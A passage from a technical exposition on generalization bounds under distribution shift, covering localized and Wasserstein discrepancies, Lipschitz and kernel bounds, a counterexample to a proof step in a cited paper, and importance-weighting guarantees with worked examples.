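The three measures in the middle row are equal because the best source model, the labelling rule and the fixed model are all the threshold at 0.5. Only the localized discrepancy depends on the direction of transfer. A narrow source concentrates its examples around 0.5, so a model with source risk 0.02 has its cut within 0.002 of that point. With a wide source, the cut can be off by 0.02 at the same risk, and a fifth of the narrow target then lies between the cut and 0.5.

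Even a discrepancy of 0 leaves slack. With the narrow source, the model whose cut is off by 0.002 has source risk 0.02 and target risk 0.002, but the bound is 0.02 because it counts source risk in full. Zhang and colleagues therefore also raise the source terms to a power $\gamma\ge1$. For $r$ below one half,

$$R_T(h)\le 2^{\gamma-1}R_S(h)^\gamma+\sup_{h',h''\in H_r}\big(R_T(h',h'')-R_S(h',h'')^\gamma\big)+\lambda.$$

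With $\gamma=2$ the first term is 0.0008 and the second 0.0024, for a total of 0.0032. A higher power shrinks the source term and enlarges the discrepancy, so the best choice depends on the pair of distributions.

Localization can discard only models that the source labels rule out. In the even-and-odd example, the model that is right on even multiples and wrong on odd ones has source risk 0, so it stays in $H_r$ however small $r$ is. It always agrees with the threshold at 0.5 on $S$ and always disagrees with it on $T$, so the localized discrepancy is 1. The source-guided and labelled discrepancies are also 1.

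Target labels can remove such a model. *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) shrinks one of the two classes in the maximum, and a small amount of labelled target data helps keep the smaller class close to the best target model. The analysis covers regression. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) lets the learner choose which points to have labelled and restricts the maximum to models that fit those labels to within a tolerance. In the even-and-odd example, the model to be removed is wrong on every odd multiple, so a single labelled target point excludes it, and the discrepancy among the remaining threshold models is at most 0.002.

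## What a Lipschitz loss adds

None of the bounds based on pairs of models takes into account how close target inputs are to source inputs. The Wasserstein distance does, and if nearby inputs have similar losses, it bounds the gap in risk without reference to a hypothesis class.

Papers call a loss Lipschitz in two senses. In the first, the loss changes slowly as the data point moves, which limits the gap between $S$ and $T$. In the second, the loss changes slowly as the prediction varies at a fixed data point, which limits the error from learning on a finite sample. The second property doesn't by itself limit the gap between $S$ and $T$, although at least one recent proof uses it for that purpose.

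### Moving the source onto the target

A transport plan $\pi$ describes how to move the probability mass of $S$ so that it matches $T$. Formally, it is a joint distribution of pairs $(z,z')$ in which $z$ has distribution $S$ and $z'$ has distribution $T$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1(S,T)$ is the smallest average distance between $z$ and $z'$ over all transport plans.

Let $g(z)$ be the loss of a fixed model at the data point $z$, and suppose $|g(z)-g(z')|\le L\,d(z,z')$. Then for any plan

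$$R_T(h)-R_S(h)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[g(z')-g(z)\big]\le L\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\,d(z,z').$$

The optimal transport plan gives $R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+L\,W_1(S,T)$. Any other plan gives a valid but weaker bound. Using another plan is convenient when the source consists of altered copies of target points, because the average size of the alteration can replace $W_1$.

In the even-and-odd example, every even multiple is at least 0.001 from the nearest odd one, so no transport plan has a smaller average distance than shifting every point by 0.001. Therefore $W_1=0.001$, and a loss with Lipschitz constant 5 has a gap of at most 0.005. The proof doesn't use a density ratio, so the bound holds despite the lack of coverage.

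The bound also holds for the model that is right on even multiples and wrong on odd ones. Its loss rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.001, so $L=1000$ and the bound on the gap is 1, which is the true gap. An ordinary threshold model has the same constant, since its 0-1 loss also jumps by 1 between neighbouring points, so its bound is also 1 even though its gap is at most 0.002. The bound is loose for this model because a Lipschitz constant measures only the steepest change in a function, not how often that change occurs.

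The bound can't be improved in general. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* with the loss $|1-vz|$, where the learner chooses a weight $v$ between 0 and 1. All source data sit at $z=1$, so the learner picks $v=1$ and has source risk 0. The loss is then $|1-z|$, with $L=1$. Its average under $T$ is the target risk, and it is also the average distance between the source point 1 and the target data, so the target risk equals $W_1(S,T)$ for every $T$.

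Li and colleagues also bound the excess target risk of a model trained on the source. The bound is the sum of $L\,W_1(S,T)$, the best source risk minus the best target risk, and a sampling term that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The difference between the two best risks can be as large as $L\,W_1(S,T)$, which agrees with the earlier result that excess risk is at most twice the largest gap.

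### How the constants of loss and model multiply

A loss is usually a function of a prediction, and the prediction is a function of the input. Let $L_p$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the prediction and $L_h$ that of the model in the input. With the label held fixed,

$$|\ell(h(x),y)-\ell(h(x'),y)|\le L_p\,|h(x)-h(x')|\le L_pL_h\,d(x,x').$$

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) derives the constants for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers that output probabilities. If the predicted probability stays between $a$ and $1-a$, then $L_p=1/a$. With $a=0.01$ this is 100, so a model with $L_h=5$ has a combined constant of 500. In the even-and-odd example, its gap is at most 0.5, while the loss itself can reach 4.6. Absolute loss has $L_p=1$, so the same model's gap is at most 0.005.

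Much of the factor of 100 comes from treating the probability as the output. If the output is instead the log-odds, which a network calculates just before converting them to a probability, cross-entropy has Lipschitz constant 1. The log-odds vary more steeply with the input than the probability does, by a factor that is always at least four but not always a hundred.

The label usually changes with the input, as the prediction does. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L_p$ in the prediction and $L_y$ in the label, the hypothesis has constant $L_h$, and a rule $f$ with constant $L_f$ sets the label, then the loss is Lipschitz in the input with constant $L_pL_h+L_yL_f$. A rule that switches abruptly between classes as the input varies continuously has no finite Lipschitz constant.

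One way round this is to return to pairs of models. If every model in $H$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L_h$, the difference between two of them has constant at most $2L_h$. For absolute loss, the discrepancy distance is therefore at most $2L_hW_1(S,T)$, and the argument behind Theorem 2 gives

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+2L_hW_1(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The labelling rules can now change abruptly, and any resulting error appears in $\lambda$. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) applies a bound of this form to networks whose input is a set of points, which first requires choosing a distance between sets. Networks that average over the points are Lipschitz with respect to the earth mover's distance, which is the Wasserstein distance between the sets. Networks that take a maximum are Lipschitz with respect to the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance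 from any point in either set to the other set.

The choice of units does not affect the bound, because changing from metres to centimetres multiplies $W_1$ by 100 and divides the Lipschitz constant by 100.

### Margins in place of jumps

A classifier's 0-1 loss jumps, but the margin loss lies above it and doesn't. In a problem with two classes, let the label be $+1$ or $-1$ and let the sign of a score $s(x)$ decide the prediction, so that the margin is $y\,s(x)$. The margin loss falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to $\rho$, so its constant in the margin is $1/\rho$. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $L_s$ in the input, then

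$$R_T(h)\le R^\rho_S(s)+\frac{L_s}{\rho}W_1(S,T).$$

If the label in the even-and-odd example is $+1$ below 0.5 and $-1$ elsewhere, the score $0.5-x$ has margin $|x-0.5|$. This margin has Lipschitz constant 1 even though the label jumps at 0.5, because the score is zero there. With $\rho=0.05$, the average margin loss on the source is 0.05 and the transport term is 0.02, so the bound is 0.07. A smaller $\rho$ reduces the source term but raises the transport term. The bound is smallest when $\rho$ is about 0.032, where it equals 0.063.

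The true target error is 0, and the theorem on pairs of models bounds it by 0.002. The Lipschitz bound is looser here because it must hold for every smooth score, including scores that threshold models cannot produce.

### What smoothness in the prediction is good for

The constant $L_p$ has a separate use, which involves only the source sample. Learning theory needs the Rademacher complexity of the loss class, but it is usually easier to calculate the complexity of $H$ itself. Talagrand's contraction lemma connects them:

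$$\mathcal R_m(\ell\circ H)\le L_p\,\mathcal R_m(H),$$

where $\ell\circ H$ is the set of losses of models in $H$.

The proof deals with one example at a time. Let $\varphi(h)$ be the loss of $h$ on that example and $A(h)$ the contribution of all the others. Averaging over the example's random sign gives

$$\tfrac12\sup_{h,h'}\big[A(h)+A(h')+\varphi(h)-\varphi(h')\big]\le\tfrac12\sup_{h,h'}\big[A(h)+A(h')+L_p|h(x)-h'(x)|\big].$$

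Swapping $h$ and $h'$ leaves $A(h)+A(h')$ unchanged, so the largest value is the same without the absolute value signs. The result is the average over the sign with $L_ph(x)$ in place of the loss. Repeating this for every example proves the lemma.

For example, linear models with weights of norm at most 1, on inputs of norm at most 1, have complexity at most $2/\sqrt m$. With $m = 10{,}000$ examples, this bound is 0.02, and a loss with $L_p=4$ raises the bound to 0.08.

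For losses of the form $|h(x)-h'(x)|^q$, Mansour and colleagues use the lemma to show that the discrepancy distance can be estimated from samples. When the differences $|h(x)-h'(x)|$ lie between 0 and 1, the function that raises them to the power $q$ has Lipschitz constant $q$. The class of differences is at most twice as complex as $H$, so with the better constant in the lemma, the complexity term for each sample is $2q$ times the complexity of $H$. This term concerns only how fast sample averages approach the true ones, and it would be the same if $S$ and $T$ were identical.

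### A constant taken out of a signed difference

The contraction lemma takes a Lipschitz constant out of a sum whose terms have random signs. This step is valid because the proof averages over both values of each sign. In the gap between $S$ and $T$, however, the signs are fixed, since each point counts positively where $S$ is denser and negatively where $T$ is denser.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, bound the test error of language models whose training distribution $S$ mixes real and synthetic data. Let $h^*$ be the model with the smallest joint error, and let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the densities of the two distributions. Inequality (9) in their proof of Theorem 1 includes the step

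$$\Big|\int(p_S-p_T)\big(\ell(h,y)-\ell(h^*,y)\big)dx\Big|\le L_p\Big|\int(p_S-p_T)\,|h-h^*|\,dx\Big|.$$

The proof then replaces $|h-h^*|$ by a function from a comparison class $\mathcal G$, which by assumption is at least as large as $|h-h^*|$ everywhere and at most 1. The conclusion is

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)+R_T(h^*)+L_pD_{\mathcal G}(S,T).$$

The inequality $|\ell(h,y)-\ell(h^*,y)|\le L_p|h-h^*|$ holds at every point. Averaging under a single distribution preserves it, but integrating against $p_S-p_T$ does not, because that difference changes sign. The integral of the larger function can be zero while the integral of the smaller one is not. Replacing $|h-h^*|$ with a still larger function does not fix this.

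An example with two regions shows the failure. Let the loss be $(h(x)-y)^2/2$, which has $L_p=1$ when outputs and labels lie between 0 and 1. Let $H$ consist of the constant models $h=1$ and $h^*=0$, and let $\mathcal G$ contain only the constant function 1.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Share under S | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share under T | 1 | 0 |
| Label | 0 | 1/2 |
| Loss of $h=1$ | 1/2 | 1/8 |
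| Loss of $h^*=0$ | 0 | 1/8 |
| Difference in loss | 1/2 | 0 |
| Difference in prediction | 1 | 1 |

All the assumptions hold. The joint error is 0.0625 for $h^*$ and 0.8125 for $h$, so $h^*$ is the better model. The constant function 1 is at least as large as $|h-h^*|$ everywhere.

The left side of the disputed step sums the change in share times the difference in loss over the two regions, which gives $|-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot0|=0.25$. On the right side, the difference in prediction is the same in both regions, so the two changes in share cancel and the result is 0. The step therefore requires $0.25 \le 0$, which is false.

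The conclusion also fails. The source risk of $h$ is 0.3125, the two risks of $h^*$ add up to 0.0625, and the discrepancy over $\mathcal G$ is 0, so the bound is 0.375, but the target risk of $h$ is 0.5.

This example refutes inequality (9) as a general statement. It therefore leaves Theorem 1, and the bound for mixtures that depends on it, without a valid proof. Theorem 1 may still be true, because it concerns wide networks trained by gradient descent and has additional terms.

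### Repairing the step

The most direct repair is to put the differences in loss into the comparison class, so that no constant has to be factored out. The discrepancy in the example is then at least 0.25, and with that value the bound is 0.625, which is above 0.5. As with the loss class, this requires target labels. In the example, the difference between $h$ and $h^*$ is the same size in both regions but changes the loss only in region A, and the faulty step loses this distinction by discarding the labels.

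Without target labels, the Lipschitz inequality can still help if it comes one line earlier, while the average is under $T$ alone:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h)&\le R_T(h^*)+L_p\,\mathbb{E}_T|h-h^*|\\
&\le R_T(h^*)+L_p\,\mathbb{E}_S|h-h^*|+L_pD_{\mathcal G}(S,T),
\end{aligned}$$

provided that $\mathcal G$ contains $|h-h^*|$ itself and not merely something larger. This bound is 1 in the example. It is valid but weak, because a small squared loss is compatible with a much larger absolute difference.

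The difficulty disappears with absolute loss, because the absolute difference between two models' predictions is the loss between them. The same function then appears under both distributions, which is how the discrepancy distance of Mansour and colleagues avoids the problem. If we change the loss in the example from half the squared error to the absolute error, the source risk of $h$ is 0.75 and the joint error of $h^*$ is 0.25. The discrepancy is still 0, so the bound is 1, which equals the target risk.

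The other option is to assume that the loss is Lipschitz in the input. If the two regions shrink to single points at distance 1, turning $S$ into $T$ means moving half the mass a distance of 1, so $W_1=0.5$. The loss of $h$ changes from 1/2 to 1/8 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is $L=0.375$. The transport bound is $0.3125+0.375\times0.5=0.5$, which again equals the target risk and doesn't involve $h^*$.

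Taking absolute values inside the integral would also make the step valid, but it would replace $p_S-p_T$ with $|p_S-p_T|$. The result would be a total variation bound, which has the looseness that a function-class discrepancy is supposed to avoid.

### Adding a term for changed labels

The transport argument so far treats an input and its label as a single data point and requires the loss to be smooth in both. Chen and Xia treat inputs and labels separately, which shows how much of the bound comes from changes in each.

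They start from a plan $\gamma$ that pairs source inputs $x$ with target inputs $x'$. For each pair they compare the distribution of labels at $x$ under $S$ with the distribution of labels at $x'$ under $T$, and pair those labels as cheaply as possible too. A pair of labelled points then satisfies

$$|\ell(h(x'),y')-\ell(h(x),y)|\le L_pL_h\,d(x,x')+L_y\,d(y,y').$$

Averaging over the pairs gives

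$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+L_pL_h\,C_X+L_y\,C_Y,$$

where $C_X$ is the cost of moving the inputs and $C_Y$ is the average Wasserstein distance between the label distributions at paired inputs. There is no joint error, since the proof never compares $h$ with a second model. Labels can be random, and they can be numbers, classes or vectors, as long as there is a distance between them.

Earlier bounds with an explicit label term, such as the total variation bound with $R_S(f_S,f_T)$, compare the two labelling rules at the same input. Chen and Xia object that this term has no definite value when the distributions don't overlap. In the even-and-odd example, $R_S(f_S,f_T)$ depends on the labels the target rule assigns to even multiples, which never appear in target data. Pairing each even multiple with the odd multiple to its right avoids the need for those labels.

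With 0 and 1 as labels, absolute loss and that pairing, the label term behaves sensibly:

- if both rules cut at 0.5, every pair has matching labels and $C_Y=0$;
- if the target rule cuts at 0.6 instead, 50 of the 500 pairs have different labels and $C_Y=0.1$;
- if every source label is 0 and every target label is 1, then $C_Y=1$.

In the last case, the model that always predicts 0 has source risk 0 and Lipschitz constant 0, so its bound is 1, which equals its target risk.

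The plan in the published bound minimizes the average distance plus $\beta$ times an entropy penalty, which measures how far the pairing is from matching inputs at random. When $\beta$ is above zero, exactly one plan is best, so $C_Y$ has one value. The penalty also makes $C_X$ positive when $S$ and $T$ are identical, so Chen and Xia recommend a small $\beta$. Any other plan also gives a valid bound, and one that takes labels into account could give a smaller total.

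Chen and Xia describe their bound as estimable, unlike bounds with $\lambda$, but estimating it requires labelled target data. The estimate can also exaggerate the change when labels are noisy, because a sample usually contains only one label for each input. Suppose every label, under both distributions, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label distributions are identical, so the true $C_Y$ is 0. But two independent labels differ half the time, so if the distance between 0 and 1 is set to 1, the estimate will be about 0.5.

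### Kernel distances

MMD replaces smoothness over a distance with membership of a kernel space. A kernel $K$ assigns to each point $z$ a function $K_z$ in the space, and the value of any function $g$ in the space at $z$ is the inner product $\langle g,K_z\rangle$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_Tg-\mathbb{E}_Sg=\big\langle g,\;\mathbb{E}_TK_z-\mathbb{E}_SK_z\big\rangle\le\|g\|\;\mathrm{MMD}(S,T),$$

because the norm of the difference between the two average functions is the MMD. If $g$ is the loss of $h$, this bounds the gap in risk. The norm of the loss takes the place of the Lipschitz constant.

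*A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for distributions of graphs, using a transport distance instead of the MMD. The distance between two points $z$ and $z'$ is the norm of $K_z-K_{z'}$. A function of norm $B$ has Lipschitz constant at most $B$ in that distance, so the transport bound applies to it too. This bound is never tighter than the MMD bound, because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms.

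The transport distance can be much larger than the MMD. In the even-and-odd example with the Gaussian kernel $K(x,x')=\exp(-(x-x')^2/2s^2)$ and width $s=0.1$, each pair of neighbouring points is 0.01 apart in the kernel's distance, so the transport distance is 0.01. The MMD is only about 0.0014, because most of the small moves between neighbouring points cancel, leaving only the contributions from the two ends of the interval.

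The MMD bound requires the loss to belong to the kernel space. The space of a Gaussian kernel contains only very smooth functions, so it excludes the 0-1 loss, which jumps, and absolute loss if it has a kink where the error changes sign. Squared loss may not belong to the space even when the model and the labelling rule do. However, the square of a function from the space of $K$ belongs to the space of $K^2$, with norm at most the square of the original norm. For a Gaussian kernel, $K^2$ is a Gaussian kernel narrower by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the bound holds with the MMD of the narrower kernel.

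A small MMD does not guarantee a small gap for losses outside the kernel space. The model that is right on even multiples and wrong on odd ones has a gap of 1 at an MMD of 0.0014, so any function in the space that matches its loss must have a norm of at least about 700. Wang and colleagues build a score for valuing data from their bound, using an MMD with several kernels as the discrepancy. Even after the repair, the bound would cover their case only if the differences in loss belonged to the kernel space and had a known norm.

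### Deep networks

The Lipschitz constant of a deep network is at most the product of its layers' constants. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has constant 1. Twenty linear layers with constant 1.5 give a product of about 3,300, which makes the transport bound useless even at a distance of 0.001. The network's true constant may be far smaller, because the input that one layer stretches most need not produce an output that the next layer stretches most.

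*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), which moves from source to target through a chain of intermediate distributions, keeps separate Lipschitz constants for the loss and the classifier. It treats the loss's constant as bounded in practice and suggests controlling it further with weight normalization or a penalty on the stretch factors. Forcing every layer's factor down to 1 makes the product 1, but the network's output can then change from 0 to 1 only between inputs at least 1 apart. If the classes are closer together than that, the source risk goes up.

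Li and colleagues study robust satisficing, which accepts a set amount of extra source risk in return for a loss that grows more slowly as the distribution shifts. In their example, a learner with a tolerance of 0.6 chooses the weight 0.4 instead of 1. The loss $|1-0.4z|$ has Lipschitz constant 0.4 and source risk 0.6. If all target data are at $z=3$, the target risk is 0.2, compared with 2 for ordinary training. If they are all at $z=1.2$, it is 0.52, compared with 0.2 for ordinary training. So a smaller constant lowers target risk only when the shift is large enough, and a learner without target data doesn't know whether it is.

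Chen and Xia consider the constants of large models, such as the image network ResNet-50 or Transformers, difficult to analyse, so they treat the output of the network's inner layers as the input space. The model $h$ is then only the final layer, a linear classifier whose constant is easy to calculate. The distance between $S$ and $T$ is then measured between these internal representations, so it must be remeasured for every network. Shrinking the representation tenfold reduces the distance but requires final weights ten times larger for the same outputs, so nothing is gained. If the network maps source and target inputs with different labels to the same place, $C_X$ falls but $C_Y$ rises.

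Lipschitz models also allow some guarantees when $S$ doesn't cover $T$, as Odunlami and colleagues show, but those guarantees depend on the same constants.

### Squared loss without limits

Squared loss gets steeper as the error grows, so it has a Lipschitz constant only if outputs and labels are limited in size. If they all lie between $-M$ and $M$, its constant with respect to the prediction is $4M$, as Mansour and colleagues calculate. Without such a limit, a small Wasserstein distance no longer guarantees a small gap between training and target loss.

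Suppose the model predicts $h(x)=x$, the correct label is always 0, and all source inputs are at 0. Moving one ten-thousandth of the mass to $x=100$ gives a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01, but the squared loss at $x=100$ is 10,000, so the risk rises from 0 to 1. More generally, moving a mass of $1/n^2$ to a distance $n$ always raises the risk by 1, while the Wasserstein distance is $1/n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows.

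Clipping the outputs and labels restores a constant. So does a loss such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Squared loss itself needs a distance that penalizes long moves more heavily. Let $W_2(S,T)$ be the square root of the smallest average *squared* distance, and let the error $h(x)-y$ have Lipschitz constant $L$ in the data point. The triangle inequality for root mean squares then gives

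$$\sqrt{R_T(h)}\le\sqrt{R_S(h)}+L\,W_2(S,T).$$

In the example with $x=100$, $W_2$ is 1 and the two sides are equal. With a source risk of 0.01 and $L\,W_2=0.1$, the target risk is at most 0.04.

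## Theorems that use the density ratio

The bounds so far add a discrepancy to the source risk. A density ratio allows bounds that instead multiply the source risk by a factor, so they shrink to zero as it does. Unlike the transport bounds, these bounds require coverage. They also assume covariate shift, meaning that the labelling rule is the same for both distributions.

### Target risk as a weighted source average

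Suppose the inputs form a finite set, and let $p(y|x)$ be the probability of label $y$ at input $x$ under both distributions. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h)&=\sum_x T(x)\sum_y p(y|x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\\
&=\sum_x S(x)\,w(x)\sum_y p(y|x)\,\ell(h(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces $T(x)$ with $S(x)w(x)$. Coverage allows this for every input, because an input with $S(x)=0$ also has $T(x)=0$ and drops out of both sums. For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. Enabe and Provasi (2026) prove the general version in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* using the Radon–Nikodym theorem, which guarantees that $w$ exists under coverage.

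Because the labelling rule is shared, $w$ depends only on the input. If the rule changed, the correct weight would be $w(x)$ times the ratio of the two label probabilities at $x$, and estimating it would require target labels. If coverage fails, the weighted average leaves out the loss on inputs that $S$ never produces.

Putting a constant loss of 1 into the identity gives $\mathbb{E}_S w=1$, so the ratio always averages 1 under the source.

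### A cap on the ratio

If $w(x)\le B$ for every input, the identity gives at once

$$R_T(h)\le B\,R_S(h).$$

In the mail example the largest ratio is 4, so the filter's target risk is at most 4 × 0.037 = 0.148. This equals the risk in the earlier worst case, where all the filter's errors are on personal mail. For any hypothesis class, a model with no errors on $S$ also has none on $T$.

However, the cap is a crude summary. If some kind of mail makes up a millionth of $S$ and a thousandth of $T$, then $B$ is at least 1,000, even though errors on that mail can add at most 0.001 to the target risk.

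### A finite moment in place of a cap

Many pairs of distributions have a ratio with no upper limit. Hölder's inequality then gives a weaker bound if some moment of the ratio is finite. Choose $s>1$ and let $t$ satisfy $1/s+1/t=1$. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_S[w\,\ell]\le\big(\mathbb{E}_S w^s\big)^{1/s}\big(\mathbb{E}_S\ell^{\,t}\big)^{1/t}\le\big(\mathbb{E}_S w^s\big)^{1/s}R_S(h)^{1/t}.$$

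The last step uses $\ell^{\,t}\le\ell$. With $s=2$, the bound is the product of the square roots of the ratio's second moment and the source risk. As $s$ grows, $t$ approaches 1 and the bound approaches the one that assumes a cap on the ratio.

Suppose $T$ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and $S$ has density $2x$ there, so that source data are scarce near 0. The ratio $1/(2x)$ has no cap, and $\mathbb{E}_Sw^s$ is finite only for $s<2$, where it equals $2^{1-s}/(2-s)$. Taking $s=1.5$ gives $R_T\le1.26\,R_S^{1/3}$. A model that is wrong exactly when $x<0.01$ has source risk 0.0001 and target risk 0.01, and the bound on its target risk is 0.058. Models that are wrong exactly when $x$ is below some threshold satisfy $R_T=\sqrt{R_S}$, so no constant multiple of the source risk bounds the target risk of all of them.

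### How the ratio changes learning rates

Odunlami and colleagues carry these two inequalities over to a classifier trained on $n$ synthetic examples by minimizing the log loss. At each input, let $K(x)$ be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's label probabilities from the true ones, which is the model's expected log loss minus the lowest possible. Their proof starts from

$$\text{excess target error}\le\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_T K},$$

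where the excess is over the best possible classifier. It then replaces $\mathbb{E}_TK$ with $\mathbb{E}_S[wK]$ and bounds that by a cap or by Hölder's inequality. Standard theory bounds $\mathbb{E}_SK$ by $\varepsilon+r_n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest source average of $K$ that any model in the class can reach and $r_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Up to constants, their Theorem 3 gives these rates:

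| Condition on the ratio | Bound on excess target error | Rate when $\varepsilon=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $S=T$ (for comparison) | $(\varepsilon+r_n)^{1/2}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| Capped at $B$ | $(\varepsilon+r_n)^{1/2}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| Finite $s$-th moment | $(\varepsilon+r_n)^{1/(2t)}$ | $n^{-1/(4t)}$ |

Capping the density ratio at $B$ does not change the rate and multiplies the bound by only $\sqrt B$. With a finite second moment and no cap, $t=2$ and the rate is $n^{-1/8}$, so halving the bound takes 256 times as much data, compared with 16 times under a cap. These rates apply to the bound, and actual errors may fall faster. Odunlami and colleagues themselves describe the step from KL divergence to error as very pessimistic.

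They tested the capped case with real data uniform on a ring and synthetic data uniform on a disk containing it, training small neural networks on each from 100 random seeds. The median error on real data fell at a similar pace for both kinds of training, which is consistent with the theorem. With few examples, though, the results of synthetic training varied much more from seed to seed. This is because the density ratio is a constant $B$ on the ring and 0 elsewhere, so only about one synthetic example in $B$ lands on the ring, and a small sample may leave parts of the ring empty.

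### Importance weighting

The identity also suggests a training method. Importance weighting minimizes

$$\hat R_w(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

over a source sample. Its expected value is the target risk of $h$, so the method aims at the right quantity even though every label comes from $S$. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, trace it to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

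Whether weighting changes the choice of model depends on the hypothesis class. The filter in the mail example has error rates of 0.01 on work mail, 0.05 on newsletters and 0.20 on personal mail, which give it a source risk of 0.037 and a target risk of 0.094. A second filter that is wrong 5% of the time on every kind of mail has a risk of 0.05 on both distributions. With unlimited data and only these two filters to choose from, ordinary training picks the first and weighted training picks the second. If the class also contained a filter with rates 0.01, 0.05 and 0.05, both methods would pick it, because it is at least as good as the other two on every kind of mail. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that weighting helps in the long run only when the model is misspecified, meaning that the class lacks the best predictor.

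With limited data, weighting can matter even for a well-specified model. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) finds that unweighted training achieves the best possible rate when the density ratio is bounded. When the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, unweighted training still converges to the right function, but more slowly than the best rate. A weighted version reaches that rate up to logarithmic factors.

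### What a weighted example is worth

Weighting removes the bias but adds noise. For a fixed model, the variance of $\hat R_w(h)$ is

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}_S[w^2\ell^2]-R_T(h)^2\Big)\le\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]-R_T(h)^2\Big),$$

so the second moment of the ratio limits the variance. Bernstein's inequality turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat R_w(h)-R_T(h)|\le\frac{2B\ln(2/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]-R_T(h)^2\big)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

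*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) derives this form for weights that depend on the label, and the same argument works for weights that depend on the input. The cap $B$ appears only in the first term, which shrinks faster.

For the mail example,

$$\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]=\frac{0.4^2}{0.7}+\frac{0.2^2}{0.2}+\frac{0.4^2}{0.1}\approx2.03.$$

With 1,000 messages and 95% confidence, the two terms are 0.010 and 0.122. The usual rule of thumb divides the sample size by the second moment, so 1,000 weighted messages are equivalent to about 490 messages from the target.

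That exchange rate compares worst cases, and the rate for a particular model can be worse. The filter makes most of its errors on personal mail, where the weight is 4, so $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2\ell^2]$ is 0.332 and the variance of one weighted loss is 0.323. The variance of one unweighted loss on target mail is 0.085, so 1,000 weighted messages estimate this filter's risk about as precisely as 260 messages from the target.

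The guarantee can also be tighter than the bound based on the second moment. If the density ratio is at most $B$, then $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2\ell^2]=\mathbb{E}_T[w\ell^2]\le B\,R_T(h)$, so the weighted loss of a model with low target risk has low variance. For the filter, this replaces 2.03 with 0.376, which reduces the second term from 0.122 to 0.052.

### Ratios without a cap

Bernstein's inequality needs a cap on the weights. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove a guarantee that needs only a finite second moment and holds for every model in $H$ at once:

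$$R_T(h)\le\hat R_w(h)+2^{5/4}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]}\left(\frac{p\ln(2en/p)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}\right)^{3/8}.$$

Here $p$ is the pseudo-dimension of the loss class, an extension of the VC dimension to real-valued functions. The exponent is 3/8, whereas a bounded loss would allow 1/2. With $p=10$ and the second moment from the mail example, the added term is 1.23 for 1,000 examples, which is too large to guarantee anything, and 0.12 for a million. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) explains that weighting needs its own theory because most generalization bounds assume a bounded loss, and a loss multiplied by an unbounded weight is not bounded.

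A finite second moment is a demanding condition. If $S$ and $T$ are normal distributions with the same variance and means $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the second moment is $e^{\Delta^2}$. For $\Delta=1$ it is 2.7. For $\Delta=3$ it is about 8,100, and a million weighted examples are about as useful as 120 unweighted ones. Small shifts in many dimensions also add up, so a shift of half a standard deviation in each of 100 independent coordinates gives $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

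Differences in variance can be worse. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) derives which moments of the density ratio are finite when the target is the wider of two normal distributions. The second moment is infinite once the target's variance is at least twice the source's. If the target is narrower, the ratio is bounded, so a source that is too wide is much safer than one that is too narrow.

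For a fixed model, the average of $w\ell$ converges to its mean, the target risk, whenever that mean is finite, by the law of large numbers. Without a finite second moment, it does not converge at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The 2019 review states that an importance-weighted classifier converges only if the expected squared weight is finite, which is too strong a condition for the weighted risk of a fixed model.

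One remedy is to clip the weights at some level $c$. This biases the weighted risk downward by at most $\mathbb{E}_S[(w-c)_+]$, where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. In the example with source density $2x$, the bias is at most $1/(4c)$. Clipping at 10 gives a bias of at most 0.025 and reduces the second moment of the weights from infinity to 1.75. Clipping at 100 gives a bias of at most 0.0025 and a second moment of 2.9.

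### Errors in a learned ratio

Outside constructed examples, somebody has to estimate the ratio. Let $\hat w$ be the estimate. Enabe and Provasi split the error of the weighted risk into two parts:

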